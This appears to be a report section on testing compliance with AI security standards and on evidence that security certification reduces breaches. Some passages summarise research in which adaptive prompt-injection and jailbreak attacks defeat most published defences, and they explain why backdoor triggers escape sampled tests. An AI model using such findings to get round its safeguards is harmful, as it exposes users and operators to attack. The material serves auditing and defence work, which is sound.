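CEN-CENELEC's introduction to the draft sets out four principles for interpreting it, two of which affect how anyone could test compliance. Principle 4 contains the draft's disclaimer about guarantees and says the aim is appropriate resilience, in line with the state of the art.

This is realistic, because no system could meet a standard that demanded complete protection. It also means one successful sticker does not prove the tunnel system fails to comply. Someone has to decide how many successful attacks are too many, so the acceptance criteria become more important.

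Principle 3 allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as it can justify them in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because the dedicated defences that machine learning often needs are not yet mature or widely deployed, according to an NCSC paper reported by Digital Watch. A guard who looks at every lorry may protect the tunnel better than an experimental filter, so a rule should not force the provider to buy the filter.

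However, the provider writes the justification and saves money if it is accepted. Two providers with identical cameras could take different measures and both claim to comply, which is hard to reconcile with objective criteria. The principle would do little harm if an alternative measure had to pass the same tests as the measure it replaced, but if a written justification could replace the tests, a provider could hardly fail. The published sample does not make clear which applies.

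### What 300 failed attacks show

An AI system that passes a security test may still have vulnerabilities. Under ETSI's guide to testing the security of AI, TR 104 066, as summarized by Mavroyiannos and colleagues, a pass means only that the test detected no vulnerability. The guide also covers criteria for deciding when to stop testing.

Suppose testers send an email assistant 300 independent attacks and all of them fail. If each attack had a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of all 300 failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. It would be even lower if the success rate were higher, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no attack succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

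If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed, because the chance that every try fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The table shows how many failed attacks it takes to rule out a success rate that high.

| Attacks tested, all failed | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
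| 300 | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate could be far lower. But to be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, a buyer would need about 58,000 test attacks without a single success. A program can send that many emails, but writing 58,000 meaningfully different attacks is much harder.

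The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. Suppose the 300 emails expressed only ten ideas, each worded 30 ways, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The testers then ran only ten separate tests, and ten failed attempts rule out only a success rate above about 26%.

Real attacks succeed often enough for this to matter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by He and Zharmagambetov, reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models with hidden instructions. Of their 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both of these models now have successors.

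The competition shows that sampling can be useful for comparing models, since a buyer would want to know about a 17-fold difference. Sampling is less promising as the basis for a pass mark. If a standard required no successful attacks in 300 attempts, a model with an attack success rate of 0.5% would pass only about 22% of the time, so even the best model in the competition would usually fail. The same model would pass about 72% of the time if its developer could run the test five times and report only the best result. The standard would therefore also have to require developers to report every run.

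### Attackers who adapt

The figure of 1% holds only for attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker will change tactics.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's restrictions). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed set, but more than 95% of the adapted ones. An auditor who used only the fixed set could have recorded a 1% attack success rate for a defence that would rarely stop a determined attacker.

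Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The participants' attacks succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

These results assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because the researchers wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much an attack would cost. They also tested each defence by itself, whereas a company can combine several. An ordinary criminal would therefore probably succeed less than 90% of the time.

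Later studies nevertheless report similar results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adjusted its approach over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026) still described defences as usually doing well on fixed benchmarks but failing once attackers could adapt to them.

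A standard can require testers who know the defence and have time to adapt their attacks to it. This makes the test more realistic, but the results are harder to compare because they depend heavily on the testers' skill. A successful attack shows that the defence can fail. If the testers find no such attack, another team with an extra week might still have found one.

### What a mathematical proof covers

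A proof avoids this problem because it covers every input in a defined set, including those that no tester would think of. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its text on ISO/IEC 24029-2 that nobody can test every possible input to a neural network, because there are too many or their range can't be defined exactly. Even a tiny greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels. If each pixel can become up to two steps lighter or darker, it can take five values, so the image has 5⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 548 digits.

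One common type of proof works with ranges of pixel values instead of a single image. Suppose a toy network takes two pixels, x and y, calculates the score 2x − y, and reports a dangerous-goods plate if the score is above zero. If the camera records x = 1 and y = 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1, then x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and y between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is above zero, so no change of that size can hide the plate. A proof for a real network carries the ranges through millions of such calculations, layer by layer.

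The ranges can become too wide. Suppose another network calculates a = x and b = x, and then the score a − b + 0.1. The true score is always 0.1, because a and b are equal, so the network is safe. But a method that tracks their ranges separately allows a to be 0.9 while b is 1.1. This gives a lowest score of −0.1, so the method cannot show that the network is safe.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) guides users in choosing and applying formal methods. These methods can produce a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the rule being checked) or an inconclusive result. An auditor can use a proof or a counterexample, but a developer whose result is inconclusive has to go back to testing.

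A proof also covers only a defined set of changes. The tunnel's provider might prove that no change of two brightness steps per pixel hides a particular plate. A sticker changes a few pixels by much more than that, so the proof does not apply to it. To prove something about stickers, the provider would have to define their possible sizes, positions and patterns, and a larger set of possibilities makes an inconclusive result more likely.

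For language, it is not even clear what counts as a small change. Adding the word "not" to an email changes very little text but can reverse its meaning. A prompt injection may add a whole paragraph.

ISO/IEC (2025) are adding a third part to the series, on statistical methods. Their draft of December 2025 explains that these methods are not "sound", meaning that they don't provide guarantees as formal methods can, but that they can search a much wider range of inputs and find counterexamples. The draft also warns that moving a network to different hardware can change its numerical accuracy and therefore its robustness, so a laboratory result may not hold for the cameras in the tunnel.

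Under one of the draft's methods, testers apply a disturbance such as typing errors to many inputs and count how often the network fails. The organisation must set a threshold beforehand, based on the task and good practice, and justify it in writing. If the failure rate is below the threshold, the network counts as robust. Setting the threshold first stops a developer from fitting it to the results, but the developer can still choose a lenient one, so two products that both count as robust may have met very different limits.

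The draft's clause on measuring adversarial robustness has two sentences. It suggests counting how often the network gives a wrong answer when an attacker may change the input by up to a fixed maximum, but it does not specify the maximum. Both sentences use "can", so neither is a requirement. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the AI Act, expected this third part to cover methods for assessing adversarial robustness. The paper also notes that the second part has not become a European standard. The series does not yet contain a ready-made test of resistance to a determined attacker that prEN 18282 could use.

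### Whether anyone can prevent prompt injection

In the NCSC's most direct answer, a December 2025 post titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, technical director David C writes that "it's very possible that prompt injection attacks may never be totally mitigated". This is because a language model, unlike a database, has no firm boundary between instructions and data. The post recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

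This judgement is based on how current models work, and "very possible" does not rule out a different kind of model that keeps instructions and data apart. But the results against adaptive attackers fit the judgement well, and standards writers have to work with today's models. Under ISO and IEC's drafting rules, a committee could not require an assistant to be immune to prompt injection, because no known test could verify immunity.

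The draft standard prEN 18282's coverage of prompt injection looks thin given the scale of the problem. OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language model applications should consider, according to David C. The draft defines its direct and indirect forms, but the measures for generative AI take up about a page at most and don't include the five types of measure listed for other threats. Prompt injection also doesn't appear in any heading in the clause on testing, though the requirements may still cover it under a more general heading, such as red-team testing.

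The post suggests a form of least privilege that would make part of the problem testable. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should fall to that person's level, so an assistant could not send mail while it was reading a stranger's message. Ordinary code enforces the limit, and the model cannot override it. An auditor can order the assistant to send a message and check that the code blocks it.

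The evidence for such safeguards is encouraging. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the only defence that held was a check in the application's own code, which examined each reply before it reached the user. It let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That would put the success rate below about 0.02% if the attacks had been independent, but attacks that build on one another are not independent. The researchers had also planted the secrets themselves, and a program can find a known password in a reply much more easily than it can recognise a customer's private news in different words.

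Limits of this kind make an assistant less useful. One that cannot send mail while it reads messages from strangers cannot answer those messages by itself, which may be what the customer bought it to do.

Logging can help by reducing the number of tries an attacker gets. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so their failed attempts may reveal them. If the success rate is 1% and the operator blocks an attacker after 20 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 18%, compared with near certainty after 1,000 tries. The operator has to block the person, not just the email address, because a new address is free.

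### What an auditor can verify

Whether an auditor can check a requirement depends mostly on what it covers. An auditor can verify a rule about permissions or records fairly directly, but can only sample how a model responds to people trying to fool it.

| Requirement | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Read the settings, then log in with each type of account and try forbidden actions | An unknown software flaw may offer a way round |
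| Logging | Carry out 20 known actions and look for all of them in the log | Staff may not read the log |
| Data provenance | Compare the files with the recorded sources and hashes | The source itself may have been false |
| Resistance to small, defined input changes | Attempt a mathematical proof | The proof may be inconclusive, and larger changes fall outside it |
| Resistance to prompt injection, larger input changes and data extraction | Sample, with testers who can adapt | Other attacks may work |
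| Absence of a backdoor | Check where the model came from, then sample | The trigger may not be in the sample |

Backdoors are especially hard to find by sampling, because testers have to try the right trigger. If the trigger is one word out of 100,000 and testers try 300 words at random, they have a 0.3% chance of finding it. If the trigger is two words in a particular order, there are 10 billion possibilities. Testers who can examine the inside of the model may do better than chance, but for most buyers, records of where the model and its data came from will be more informative than the test.

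The first three rows are mostly the ordinary security measures that supporters of baseline standards rely on, and for these the supporters can fairly claim that an auditor's signature is evidence of compliance. The sceptics' argument applies mainly to the last two rows, where stricter standards could improve the sampling but could not make the tests exhaustive.

The drafting rules that Metanorma reproduces allow a committee to require performance data from the supplier of a complex product instead of setting a limit for every property, as long as the standard specifies how to measure those properties. Under such a standard, the seller of an email assistant would have to state how many attacks the testers made, how many succeeded, what the testers knew and which version they attacked. A buyer could then compare two assistants without anyone having to agree on a pass mark. The rules do not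 allow this for health and safety requirements, so someone would still have to set a limit on how many tankers the tunnel cameras may miss.

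## Whether organisations that follow security standards suffer fewer breaches

Tests before release measure how often hired testers get through. Researchers need breach records to learn what happens after release, when real attackers choose the target and the method.

No study seems to have compared breaches at organisations that do and do not follow an AI security standard. Most of these standards are less than a year old or still in draft, so there has hardly been time for one. The available evidence therefore comes from older standards for ordinary cybersecurity.

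### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figures

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme, launched in 2014, to help organisations protect themselves against common internet attacks. It covers firewalls, secure settings, access control, protection against malware, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a self-assessment that an outside body reviews. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year.

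Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them better against common threats. But the organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security. Pye Tait Consulting thought these organisations were probably overconfident, but the holders may have been too.

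The evaluation did not try to count attacks, because they may be rare and victims may not disclose them. Its closest measure was a question to 315 holders that used the scheme to manage risks from suppliers. Only 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they started doing so, 35% had not, and 57% could not tell.

Officials rely more on insurance claims. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to claim on cyber insurance. A year later the agency reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy, and NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) raised the figure to 92%. When the government published the evaluation, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark cited the 92% figure and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working" (The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*).

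These percentages are hard to interpret without the number of claims. If 25 of every 1,000 uncertified policyholders claimed in a year (an invented rate), the three figures would mean 10, 5 and 2 claims per 1,000 certified policyholders. With only 1,000 certified policyholders, the best and worst results would differ by eight claims, and chance could account for some of that difference.

Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of breaches. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a page from the company that runs the scheme, certified organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get a policy that pays up to £25,000. Some holders told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had larger policies elsewhere. Such a firm might claim on its larger policy after a serious attack, and a comparison that used only claims on the smaller one would miss that attack.

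### How a useless certificate can look effective

The insurance comparison has a deeper problem, selection bias, because organisations that choose to certify may already differ from those that do not. In an invented example, 2% of 1,000 careful firms and 10% of 1,000 careless firms suffer a breach each year. The certificate has no effect on security, but 80% of the careful firms get one and only 20% of the careless firms do. The expected breach rate is then 3.6% a year for certified firms and 8.4% for uncertified firms.

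| | Certified firms | Breaches | Uncertified firms | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 800 | 16 | 200 | 4 |
| Careless | 200 | 20 | 800 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) |

Certified firms suffer 57% fewer breaches than uncertified firms, but among careful firms, 2% suffer a breach with or without the certificate.

There is a limit to what selection can explain. Even if every careful firm certified and no careless firm did, the gap in this example would be 80%. For selection alone to produce a gap of 92%, the most careless firms would have to suffer at least 12.5 times as many breaches as the most careful. Firms may differ that much, but a mild difference in attitude would not produce such a gap. The insurance figures are some evidence that the scheme works, but 92% can't be taken as the size of its effect.

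Pye Tait Consulting's own survey suggests a selection effect, in which organisations already inclined to protect themselves are more likely to get certified. When asked how fully they would have adopted each of the five controls without the scheme, certificate holders gave average answers of 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10, though some probably overstated this. Certificate holders were also more worried about a successful attack than organisations that had never been certified (5.8 against 3.7 out of 10). The evaluation treats this as a sign that the scheme raises awareness, but worried organisations may be more likely to apply.

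CyberSmart, a company that sells certification services, reports that about 71% of certificates in the year to June 2026 went to organisations that gave their own reasons for certifying, and the rest went to organisations meeting an outside requirement. In that second group, selection can make certified firms look worse. A firm with sensitive data that must certify for a government contract may attract more attackers than an uncertified firm without such data. Good monitoring can also make a certified firm look worse, because it detects break-ins that firms with weaker monitoring miss.

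### Basic controls against known vulnerabilities

Another approach is to test whether the controls would block known attacks, without comparing firms. Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from 10,488 in a public database, covering two years before 2015. They studied four small and medium-sized businesses: a finance firm, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business. They reviewed each network and interviewed staff to work out which of the vulnerabilities applied.

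Of the 200, 137 applied to at least one business. Two researchers independently judged what would happen to each of the 137 if the business had the five Cyber Essentials controls.

| Result with the controls | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mitigated | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partly mitigated | 40 | 29.2% |
| Not mitigated | 2 | 1.5% |

This is good evidence that the controls address the problems they are meant for. Selection bias cannot explain the result, because the researchers compared the same four networks with and without the controls. But they did not attack the networks, and they assumed that staff followed the guidance almost perfectly. The assessment also covered only remote attacks with widely available tools, and left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks.

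The government's evaluation quotes an earlier report by the same group, in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities. Adding the full and partial results in the table gives 98.5%, so the 99% probably counts partial mitigation as success. This matters because 38 of the 40 partly mitigated vulnerabilities left the business exposed until another company released a patch.

### Payment cards and ISO/IEC 27001

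The payment-card standard has a longer record of breaches to study. In 2010 Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, compared breached organisations with its ordinary card-security clients. Prince (2010), in *Verizon*, reported that the breached organisations were 50% less likely to comply. According to IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals, the study drew on 200 assessments, and only 22% of organisations complied at their first assessment.

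The figure "50% less likely to comply" compares the compliance rate of breached firms with that of Verizon's clients, so it does not show that compliance halves breaches. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 firms comply, and that 100 firms are breached, 20 of them compliant. Compliance is then half as common among the breached firms (20%) as among all firms (40%), but the breach rate for compliant firms is 5%, more than 60% below the rate of about 13% for the others. The figure could therefore understate the difference, provided that the breached firms and the clients came from the same population. They may not have, because Verizon's clients had hired an assessor and some of the breached firms may not have done so.

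The apparent benefit of compliance also depends on when compliance is measured. Digital Transactions' *Study* cites another Verizon report from 2010, in which 21% of breached organisations had passed their last annual card assessment. That is almost the same as the 22% of clients that complied at first assessment, which would suggest that compliance made no difference. But the comparison is probably unfair, because a client that fails at first can fix its faults and pass later.

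The council that runs the standard made the problem worse by arguing that a fully compliant company cannot suffer a breach, so any breached company must have fallen short (Vijayan (2015)). If every breached company is counted as non-compliant, compliant companies will have a perfect record however weak the standard is. The argument does have a reasonable basis, because many companies let their compliance lapse after the assessment, according to *PCI DSS Compliance Does Not Mean Companies Are Secure From Breaches* (Weiss (2015)). A fair study would need to establish whether a company complied just before the attack, using records written before anyone knew of the breach.

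A 2011 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that organisations complying with PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, reported fewer breaches than those that did not. Over two years, 64% of compliant organisations reported no breach of card data (eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011)). Counting breaches of every kind, 63% of compliant organisations had at most one, against 22% of the others, but 88% of respondents did not agree that compliance reduced breaches (Silicon UK). They may have been wrong, since people don't notice the attacks that a control stops. Or they may have known that a competent security team accounted for both the compliance and the lack of breaches. Imperva, which sells security products, promoted the results as proof that the standard works.

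Research on ISO/IEC 27001 has often measured outcomes other than breaches, such as share prices. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 certification announcements and found that share prices rose. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) also used share prices, for both ISO/IEC 27001 and Cyber Essentials. Investors may expect a certified company to suffer fewer breaches, but they may equally expect it to win more contracts.

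PECB, which certifies against the standard and so has an interest in its success, published an article saying that none of the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 happened at a certified company. This would be strong evidence for certification only if many of the likely victims were certified. If 1% of them were certified and the list had 20 breaches, there would be an 82% chance of finding no certified company on it even if certification had no effect.

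### Two breaches behind a certificate

In August 2022, attackers stole data on 79,404 people from Advanced, a British software supplier that ran systems for the National Health Service (NHS). The data included instructions for getting into the homes of 890 of those people. The attackers also deployed ransomware, which disrupted the NHS's 111 medical helpline. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the company £3.08 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) describes how the attackers got in.

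The attackers used a valid username and password to log in through a remote-access system that did not require a second factor. They then probably used a flaw called Zerologon to gain administrator rights. Microsoft had released a patch two years earlier, but Advanced had no accurate record of whether the patch had been installed on the server.

Advanced told the regulator, the ICO, that its corporate network held Cyber Essentials Plus before the attack, but the attackers entered its health-care network, which did not. Cyber Essentials at the time required a second authentication factor where available and critical updates within 14 days, and the ICO found that a second factor would probably have prevented the theft. The breach is therefore evidence for the controls, but a study that recorded Advanced simply as "certified" would count it as evidence against them.

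The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) was hit by ransomware on 24 December 2020 despite holding Cyber Essentials Plus certification. Attackers encrypted, stole or deleted most of its data overnight, although later reviews judged its defences good, according to Audit Scotland's *SEPA continues to count cost of cyber-attack*. The Scottish Business Resilience Centre concluded in its review that complete adherence to any one standard would not have prevented the attack. Azets, which summarised the lessons of several reviews, cited the certificate as a sign that SEPA's security was reasonable for a public body of its size.

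Cooper's master's dissertation, *Mind the security gap* (2023), was more critical. Investigators suspected a phishing email, and because phishing is a common threat, Cooper argued that some part of the certification process had not worked as expected. After surveying large organisations, interviewing a former assessor and reviewing every question in the scheme, Cooper found that neither level of certificate could serve as an independent measure of assurance.

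Both judgements go further than the facts of the attack allow. When Audit Scotland reported, investigators had not established how the attackers got in, so it is hard to say either that no standard would have stopped them or that this one should have. The case does show that an organisation can pass the stricter level, satisfy reviewers and still lose most of its data.

### How far the older record applies to AI

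The older record is a fair guide to ordinary break-ins at AI companies. It may be somewhat out of date, since the insurance figures predate the rise in attacks using AI agents in late 2026.

The assessment by Such and colleagues is a poorer guide to attacks that patching cannot prevent, because patching contributed more than any other control. The controls could not mitigate two of the 137 vulnerabilities. Both came from flaws that nobody could fix, and the researchers advised replacing the equipment. Prompt injection is closer to those two than to the rest. Access control contributed least, but it may matter more for an AI agent, because tight permissions limit the harm from prompt injection.

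Frequent updates to AI systems weaken the record further. Cyber Essentials certificates last a year, and an office network may change fairly little in that time. If a developer replaces the model behind an email assistant every month, a yearly audit covers only one version out of twelve. The results of attack tests on that version may not apply to the next, even if the rules on logins and permissions do.

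Dependence on a few suppliers exposes companies to shared breaches and makes breach statistics harder to interpret. If 500 certified and 500 uncertified companies all used the same developer's model, one successful attack on the developer could expose all 1,000. A count of affected companies would then show no benefit from certification, even if certification had prevented 30 ordinary break-ins. Because the 1,000 incidents would share a single cause, they would also provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate attacks.

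### The data that would settle it

Much of the information needed to answer this question exists, but in different places. In December 2025, a British minister was asked how many organisations that reported cyber incidents had already adopted Cyber Essentials. He replied that the government knows which organisations are certified but holds no data on whether they reported an incident (Narayan (2025), in *Cybercrime*). He cited the 92% insurance figure instead.

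Insurers could match claims to the register of certificates. They would need to record what each certificate covered and whether it was valid on the day of the attack. They would also need each firm's size, sector and earlier claims to compare similar firms. Regulators could add incident reports, which would include losses that firms did not insure or chose not to claim for.

Matching cannot remove every difference between careful and careless firms, because no register records how seriously managers take security. Researchers can partly address this by studying firms that certify only because a contract requires it, since these are less likely to be the careful ones than firms that certify by choice. For example, if a large bank orders all its suppliers to certify by a certain date, researchers can compare the suppliers' breaches before and after that date with those of similar suppliers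 to a bank that made no such demand.

A randomised trial would be better still. A government could offer free certification to a randomly chosen half of a large group of firms, then compare breach rates across all the firms in each half, whether or not they were certified. Suppose the offer raised certification by 50 percentage points and lowered the share of firms with a breach from 4% to 3.5%. Certification would then have cut the risk of a breach by about one percentage point, on average, for the firms that became certified because of the offer. The study would need roughly 23,000 firms in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 3.5%.

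Studies must be far larger when breaches are rarer. In one survey of the card industry, only 119 of 1.14 million merchants had a breach in a year, according to Digital Transactions. At that rate, a study would need about 450,000 merchants in each group to detect even a halving of breaches. Studies of small firms may therefore have to count lesser incidents, such as hijacked email accounts, which are more common but easier to miss.

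For AI systems, a claim form or incident report would also have to record the model and its version, the standard the organisation followed, and whether the attacker got in through the model, for example by prompt injection, or through an ordinary weakness such as a stolen password. Without that last detail, researchers could not tell which kind of attack a standard prevents.

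## Who adopts AI security standards and what holds others back

Researchers need to know which organisations follow which standard before they can compare breaches, but no public register records this. Certificates would not provide this information either, because a company can follow EN 304 223 without telling anyone, and ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance with no requirements for an auditor to certify against.

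Certificates for management-system standards are at least partly listed in a global database run by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Users can check certificates from accredited certifiers, meaning those whose competence an official body has approved. Certifiers had uploaded more than 2.5 million certifications by January 2025 (Johnston, 2025, *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*). But nobody has to use the database, according to a notice from DAkkS, Germany's accreditation body, titled *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*. Certifiers may publish a certificate without a specific request only outside security-critical areas, and only if the customer has agreed. A company missing from the database may therefore still hold a certificate.

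### What the available figures show

ISO's annual survey counts certificates by standard. The 2024 results, in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), give a total of 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 but no figure for ISO/IEC 42001. Even the totals for older standards need careful interpretation. Certificates for ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, rose 76% in a year, from 837,978 to 1,474,118. A long-established standard is unlikely to grow that fast, so the jump probably reflects a change in who reported their numbers.

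Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is new. ISO (2025) published the rules for the bodies that certify to the standard only in July 2025. Canada had accredited its first certifier by that September, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025). BSI (2026), which sells the audits, reported "rapidly growing global demand" when it announced its third accreditation in March 2026.

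British government surveys give better figures, though mostly on subjects other than AI security standards. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) covers firms that sell security services, and its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers businesses in general. IFF Research's *AI cyber security project showcase* (2025) gives results from an earlier survey of businesses that use AI.

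| Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sellers of AI security services | November 2025 to January 2026 | 50% refer to the British Code in their work, and 48% to the "global standard", EN 304 223 |
| Businesses using, adopting or considering AI | August to December 2025 | 24% have security practices for AI |
| Businesses using AI | January and February 2024 | 47% had no specific arrangements for AI risks |

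Only the security sellers answered questions about the Code and EN 304 223, so the survey does not show how many AI developers follow either text. The sellers are also among the people most likely to know them. Of the 50, 92% had heard of the Code, but only 16% said they referred to it when dealing with clients. The 48% figure for EN 304 223 is odd because ETSI did not announce the standard until 14 January 2026, about two weeks before the survey closed. Many of these respondents probably had a draft or the earlier specification in mind.

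The 24% comes from a much larger survey, but its base includes firms that are only considering AI. About 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering it, so roughly 7% of all businesses had security practices for it. If all the firms with practices already used AI, the rate among users would be about 35%. The 2024 rate seems higher, since up to 53% of AI users could have had security arrangements, but the two surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so they cannot show a trend. A "practice" may also fall far short of a standard, since a rule against pasting customer data into a chatbot would presumably count.

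The number of firms selling AI security services in the UK has grown. DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) found 66, of which 14 did nothing else, and a count the following year found 111. The 2025 analysis used a language model to classify company websites, a method it described as experimental, so some of the growth may come from better searching.

GCSCC (2025), a cybersecurity centre at Oxford, wrote in its summary of its autumn 2025 conference that international standards for AI security "remain at the early stages of development and adoption". Speakers at the conference said that organisations put innovation and winning the AI race ahead of security.

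A year earlier, the EU-funded project HSbooster polled 25 people at its workshops on AI standards. *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation* (Caetano and Amirabdollahian, 2024) reports that 56% were familiar with the area of data privacy and security, which includes ISO/IEC 27001. Only ten answered the questions about particular standards, and none of those standards was specific to AI security. The poll probably overstates general familiarity, because people who attend workshops on standards are likely to know more about them than most.

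### What 23 European organisations expected

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what adoption involves. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the language-model company Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The organisations had between 5 and about 4,000 staff and worked in fields such as health care, finance, manufacturing and law. Kilian and colleagues do not explain how they selected them.

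Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Jäck works at an institute linked to the investment firm General Catalyst. These ties do not all favour the same conclusion, because a testing company gains from strict standards, while AI start-ups and their investors gain from lighter ones. The interviewees had a reason to stress the burden of complying, since they would have to bear it.

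They expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10% to 20% of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company put the cost of certification at more than €200,000, and legal technology companies expected to pay €200,000 to €300,000 a year. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI policy website, puts the starting point for small and medium-sized firms at about €200,000 a year, twice the lowest figure in the study.

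Such costs weigh far more on small firms. For a start-up with 20 staff, €100,000 is €5,000 per employee. A company with 4,000 staff could spend €1 million and pay only €250 per employee. But the cost figures were forecasts, made before the standards existed, and they cover the whole AI Act. At the time, JTC 21 was working on about 35 standards for the Act, and cybersecurity was one of ten areas. Nobody in the study gave a separate figure for security.

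The interviewees worried about time as much as money. Most thought the AI Act's August 2026 deadline for many high-risk systems was impractical, because meeting a single standard such as ISO/IEC 27001 typically takes 12 months, even with outside help. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, a position paper from the German industry association Bitkom, asked for 24 more months. The EU has since moved the August 2026 deadline to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). If prEN 18282 comes out in January 2027 as planned, companies will have just under 11 months to apply the final text, still a little less than the interviewees said they needed.

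The draft standards also left companies unsure what evidence assessors would accept. A manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods of checking the system's performance would count. Interviewees contrasted this with ISO/IEC 27001, where the checks are well known. The final standards should remove some of this uncertainty, unless their wording stays vague.

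Few of the companies could do much to change the draft standards. Only a small fraction took an active part in standards work, and most of the smaller ones said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly". Several thought the process favoured large corporations.

Experience seems to have mattered as well as size. Some growing start-ups that sold to several high-risk industries had been preparing since mid-2023, while very young ones struggled to plan at all. Larger health-care companies could build on their work under the EU's medical device rules, but education companies had little comparable experience. Small firms in regulated industries still had trouble finding the staff they needed. A security standard will probably spread just as unevenly, starting with companies that already have compliance staff.

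### Why security needs outside pressure

Some standards spread without a rule or subsidy. At the HSbooster workshops, Renaud di Francesco of Sony gave Bluetooth and USB as examples of standards that let devices from different makers work together. Headphones that do not follow the Bluetooth standard will not connect to customers' phones, and the customers will return them. Each maker that adopts the standard also makes it more useful to the others by adding devices to connect to.

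An email assistant that ignores a security standard still works well on the day of sale, so the customer cannot see what is missing and may never find out if no attack comes. The vendor pays for the protection immediately but benefits only if it later stops an attack. Other people would also bear much of the harm from a successful attack, which is why Roberts and Ziosi expect vendors to need outside pressure to adopt such standards.

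Suppose the measures in a standard cost the vendor of an AI assistant €100,000 a year and prevent €300,000 of expected losses, €60,000 to the vendor and €240,000 to its customers and the people who write to them. The measures are worthwhile overall, but the vendor is €40,000 better off without them. If a bank that brings the vendor €50,000 of profit a year refuses to buy the assistant without the measures, they become worth €110,000 to the vendor, and it will adopt them.

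However, security measures that two machines must share, such as the encryption between a browser and a website, can spread as Bluetooth did, because a website without the expected encryption loses visitors.

### Where the pressure comes from

The law is the most direct reason to adopt a standard. Providers of high-risk systems will have to meet the AI Act's security requirements, and following a harmonised standard makes it easier to show that they do. According to the European Commission's *Understanding standardisation AI Act*, providers that follow one are presumed to comply, and public authorities have to prove otherwise. But Kilian and colleagues cite estimates that only 10% to 20% of the EU's AI companies make high-risk systems. In Britain the Code is voluntary. About half of the AI security sellers said legislation would encourage them to offer more services.

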